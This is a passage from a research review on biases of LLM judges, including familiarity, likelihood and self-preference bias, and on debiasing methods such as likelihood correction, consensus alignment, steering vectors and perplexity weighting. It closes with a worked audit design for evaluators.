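| Neighbor | 43.3 | 72.8 | 37.3 |
| Manual | 43.5 | 65.2 | 37.4 |
| GPTOut | 48.9 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| GPTInst | 38.7 | 68.4 | 28.8 |

The gains on the adversarial parts are large, but they provide little evidence about prompted judges, because the uncorrected score here is itself a text probability and so favours likely text by construction. The adversarial pairs also suit the correction unusually well. The base model assigned the better answer a higher probability in only 29 to 37 percent of them, so always picking the less likely answer would be right about 65 percent of the time, ignoring ties. The corrected score was right 66 percent of the time on average. On the natural pairs, where the better answer was usually the more likely one, the correction made almost no difference.

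Accuracy fell on both kinds of pairs once α exceeded 0.8. Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that fluency is part of what people value and that a judge should not ignore it.

They could not use GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it to compare the answers' superficial quality and subtracted that result instead. Average accuracy rose from 65.2 to 69.8 percent, but accuracy on natural pairs fell from 88.0 to 83.5 percent. The likelihood correction produced a much larger gain, but it started from a much weaker score, so comparing the two gains is not a fair test of the explanations.

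### Why more verdicts do not reveal the bias

It is hard to choose the right amount to subtract because different amounts can be consistent with the same scores. Suppose a judge gives two texts 7.0 and 6.5, and their familiarity is −1.0 and −2.0 nats per token. The judge may be unbiased, and the first text may be better by half a point. Alternatively, both texts may deserve 7.5, and the judge may add 0.5 times the familiarity to each score.

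In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result for pairwise comparisons. If each text has its own unknown quality and a fixed value of some feature, no number of comparisons can separate quality from a preference for the feature. When they tested this on judges' preference for elaborate answers, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the size of the preference. A correction that uses only the judge's verdicts therefore needs an additional assumption, usually that the feature is unrelated to quality.

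When that assumption holds, the correction can work well. In sets of 30 answers where elaboration was pure padding, it helped five cheap judges find more of the five best answers, raising the share found by 0.20 to 0.32. Most frontier judges already found all five without it. On SummEval, where longer summaries got higher human ratings, correcting for length lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.43. Correcting for familiarity carries the same risk, since well-organised prose tends to be predictable.

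Xu, Zeng and colleagues held quality constant by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so any difference in the verdicts came from the elaboration or the order. They did not measure likelihood.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct judges without any human labels. Their method (the name stands for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) starts from Elo ratings. When two models with equal ratings meet, the usual rule gives the winner K × (1 − 0.5) points. With K fixed at 32, that is 16 points, which the loser gives up. UDA changes the rule for each comparison:

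1. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt.
2. A program converts this answer and the two competing answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing their content and style, and measures how similar they are.
3. A small neural network uses the similarities to choose K and to replace the win with a softer result.
4. The ratings change by the new amounts. If the network chooses a K of 10 and a result of 0.7, the winner gains 10 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 2 points.

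Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the network to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges' uncorrected ratings. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, served as both judges and contestants. On 100 human-labelled prompts not used in training, the standard deviation between judges fell from 194 to 71 Elo points, and the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

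The plain average of the uncorrected ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who can run all ten judges is therefore better off simply averaging their ratings. UDA would be more useful to someone who trains it once and then runs a single judge.

Agreement between judges is also a poor guide to accuracy. When the researchers removed the judge's own answer from the inputs, the judges agreed slightly more, but their correlation with human rankings fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 measured without correction. These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten contestants, but the drop suggests that similarity to the judge's own answer helps to predict the judge's errors. This is UDA's closest evidence about familiarity, since a judge can probably predict text easily when it resembles what the judge would write. But two answers can also have similar embeddings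 because they make the same claims, and the study did not measure likelihood.

Moving judges toward a consensus cannot remove a bias they all share. In the simplified model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues use to motivate UDA, each judge's bias moves part of the way to the average bias. If one judge overrates a text by 0.5 points and another underrates it by 0.3, the average bias is +0.1, and moving both halfway leaves biases of +0.3 and −0.1. If both overrate it by 0.3 points, both biases stay at +0.3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias held by most of the judges.

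The experiment could not have detected a general preference for predictable machine writing, because every contestant was a language model. Adding human writers as an eleventh contestant would show whether the consensus rates their writing lower than human judges do. Committees that vote on verdicts have the same weakness.

### Splitting the judgement into dimensions

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) changes only the judge's prompt. The judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer picked most often wins. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than a judgment about one specific quality.

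The study measured self-preference using pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. A judge's bias was the rate at which it chose its own answer in both orders, minus the equivalent rate for pairs by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased of 20 models, chose its own answer 74.1 percent of the time against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a bias of 30.7 percentage points.

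The new prompt reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 percent in four judges with a strong self-preference. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9 percent, so the average reduction for the other three was only about 10 to 19 percent, depending on how the overall average was calculated. Asking the judges to reason before giving a single verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The paper describes its baseline both as one pairwise choice and as separate scoring of each answer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from splitting the question.

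The improvement suggests that self-preference is weaker on some of the five dimensions than in an overall verdict. A bias that affected all five equally would not shrink under a majority vote. If a judge favoured its own answer 55 percent of the time on each dimension, independently, the majority would favour it 59 percent of the time. The improvement is consistent with a preference for familiar style, but also with any other vague preference, and Yang, Hu and colleagues did not measure likelihood.

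Their uncorrected results are harder to explain if familiarity is the main cause. Thirteen of the 20 models could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers. Six of these significantly favoured their own answers, but five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−22.9 points), significantly favoured other models' answers. A model's own text is nearly always the most predictable to it, so a strong familiarity bias should rarely produce a negative result. However, language models determined which answers were equal, so this measure, like the gold judgments, misses any preference the models share.

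### Changing the judge's activations

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can change the model's behaviour without retraining.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in these activations that correspond to particular biases. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that leave the content unchanged, such as a note that 87 percent of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Seven kinds of negative cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points out of ten for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Positive cues had little effect on average.

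In three open models, they then took the difference between the activations with and without each cue. Adding this difference to the activations for a clean answer lowered its score, as the cue had, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue largely restored the score. Random directions of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. The activations also helped to predict which answers the judge would mark down on three unseen benchmarks. The AUC was 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

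None of the seven cues was familiarity, and the study did not measure likelihood, but researchers could use its method to test the hypothesis. They could find the direction that separates predictable from less predictable wordings of the same content, subtract it, and check whether the judge's preference for machine writing falls.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) steers against self-preference itself. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models voted on whether each choice was justified. The researchers built one steering vector by averaging the difference in activations between biased and unbiased choices, and another by optimisation. They also fine-tuned the judge for comparison. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method reversed when the prompt hid who wrote the summaries. Only the verdicts in the first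 column were wrong to begin with.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector mostly made the judge vote against its own summary, whether or not it was better. If 30 of a judge's 100 votes for itself were unjustified, the vector would correct about 29 of those errors and create 61 new ones. Fine-tuning would correct about 15 and create 8. The vector therefore captures something about a judge choosing its own text, not about choosing it wrongly. Barzdukas and colleagues do not report whether activations along the vector rise with a summary's log-likelihood, which would show whether that something is familiarity.

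### Giving less weight to judges that find a text predictable

Wataoka and colleagues propose having a panel of judges score each text, with less weight given to a judge when the text has low perplexity under it. This correction follows from the hypothesis. They do not give a formula, but one option is to weight each judge by its log perplexity. Suppose three judges give a text 8, 6 and 6, and its perplexity is 2 for the first judge and 4 for the others. The weights are then in the ratio 1:2:2, and the panel's average score falls from 6.67 to 6.4.

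This requires token probabilities from every judge, which rules out many closed models. The evaluator would also have to measure likelihood per word or per byte to make the judges comparable.

The method could also give too little weight to the best-qualified judge. A good contract will be predictable to a model trained on many legal documents, and that model may be the only judge able to spot a missing clause. If a text is equally predictable to all the judges, their relative weights do not change, so the method does not correct a preference they all share.

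Subtracting points for predictability would address shared taste but also penalise clear writing. The average penalty might be small. In the SummEval data, the summaries that experts rated most coherent were only about 0.10 nats per token more predictable than those they rated least coherent. Subtracting half a point per nat would therefore lower their scores by about 0.05 points relative to the least coherent ones. Individual texts could lose much more, especially short, plain answers to simple questions.

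No published study appears to have tested Wataoka and colleagues' weighting. A fair test would compare it with an unweighted average of the same judges, since UDA's results show how well such an average can perform.

### An audit an evaluator could run

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an LLM judge can fairly compare chatbots with human writers. For each of 400 prompts, the evaluator collects three answers, one from a person, one from a model in the judge's family and one from an unrelated model, for a total of 1,200 texts. Four open judges, each from a different family, rate every text from 1 to 10 without seeing who wrote it.

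Researchers should first check that each judge can make comparisons at all. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth family, Falcon, from their main panel because it rated 88.5 percent of pairs as ties, compared with 3.4 percent for the others. Using equal numbers of judges from each family also matters, because changing the makeup of their panel changed 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes.

The evaluator then runs each text through each judge once more, preceded by its prompt, and records the log-likelihood per word over the whole text. At least two readers, who also don't know who wrote each answer, rate all three answers to 200 randomly chosen prompts. Another LLM should not replace these readers, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that using LLM ratings as the standard can make the analysis circular.

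For each of the 600 texts with human ratings, the evaluator fits this equation:

judge's score − readers' score = leniency + s × shared familiarity + d × extra familiarity + own text + same family + length + noise

Shared familiarity is the text's average log-likelihood per word across the four judges. Extra familiarity is how far a given judge's log-likelihood per word exceeds that average. The evaluator can also estimate d without readers, because the judges rate the same text and comparing their scores cancels out its quality. Estimating s requires the readers because, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues explain, a text's shared familiarity is fixed, so the judges' scores alone cannot separate it from quality.

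The numbers in this example are invented. Readers give the human texts an average of 6.5 and the machine texts 6.4, while the judge gives them 6.6 and 7.1. The judge's excess gap is 0.5 − (−0.1), or 0.6 points. The machine texts have 0.4 nats more shared familiarity and 0.1 nats more extra familiarity, and the estimates of s and d are 0.5 and 0.8 points per nat. Familiarity accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.28 points, a little under half of the excess. The other terms in the equation show how much of the rest is associated with length, authorship or family.

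If the standard deviation is 1 point for the noise and 0.4 nats for shared familiarity, 600 texts let the evaluator estimate s with a margin of error of about 0.2 points per nat, which is small enough to detect an s of 0.5 but not 0.1. Correlated features such as simplicity could still inflate the estimate, and readers' own liking for familiar text could hide part of the bias. The evaluator could check for this by running the controlled rewording experiment described earlier on 100 of the texts. If the judge's scores fall by about s points for each nat of lost familiarity, predictability itself is the likely cause.

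The evaluator could then subtract the estimated effect of familiarity, or use a more flexible correction. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that uses human preferences to learn where a judge is overconfident, then adjusts the judge's confidence. The method reduced the error associated with model family by a median of about 46 percent across four datasets, and raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points across five. It did not use likelihood, but an evaluator could add the difference in likelihood as an input. If this reduced the error further when length and model family were already included, likelihood would be adding information that they do not provide, though the method cannot establish causes.

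The evaluator should fit any correction on half of the human-rated prompts and keep it only if it improves agreement with readers on the other half. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested a similar rule for elaboration. With at least 10 trusted comparisons, the rule never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each sample size. But with 40 comparisons, it switched on a helpful correction only 59 percent of the time.
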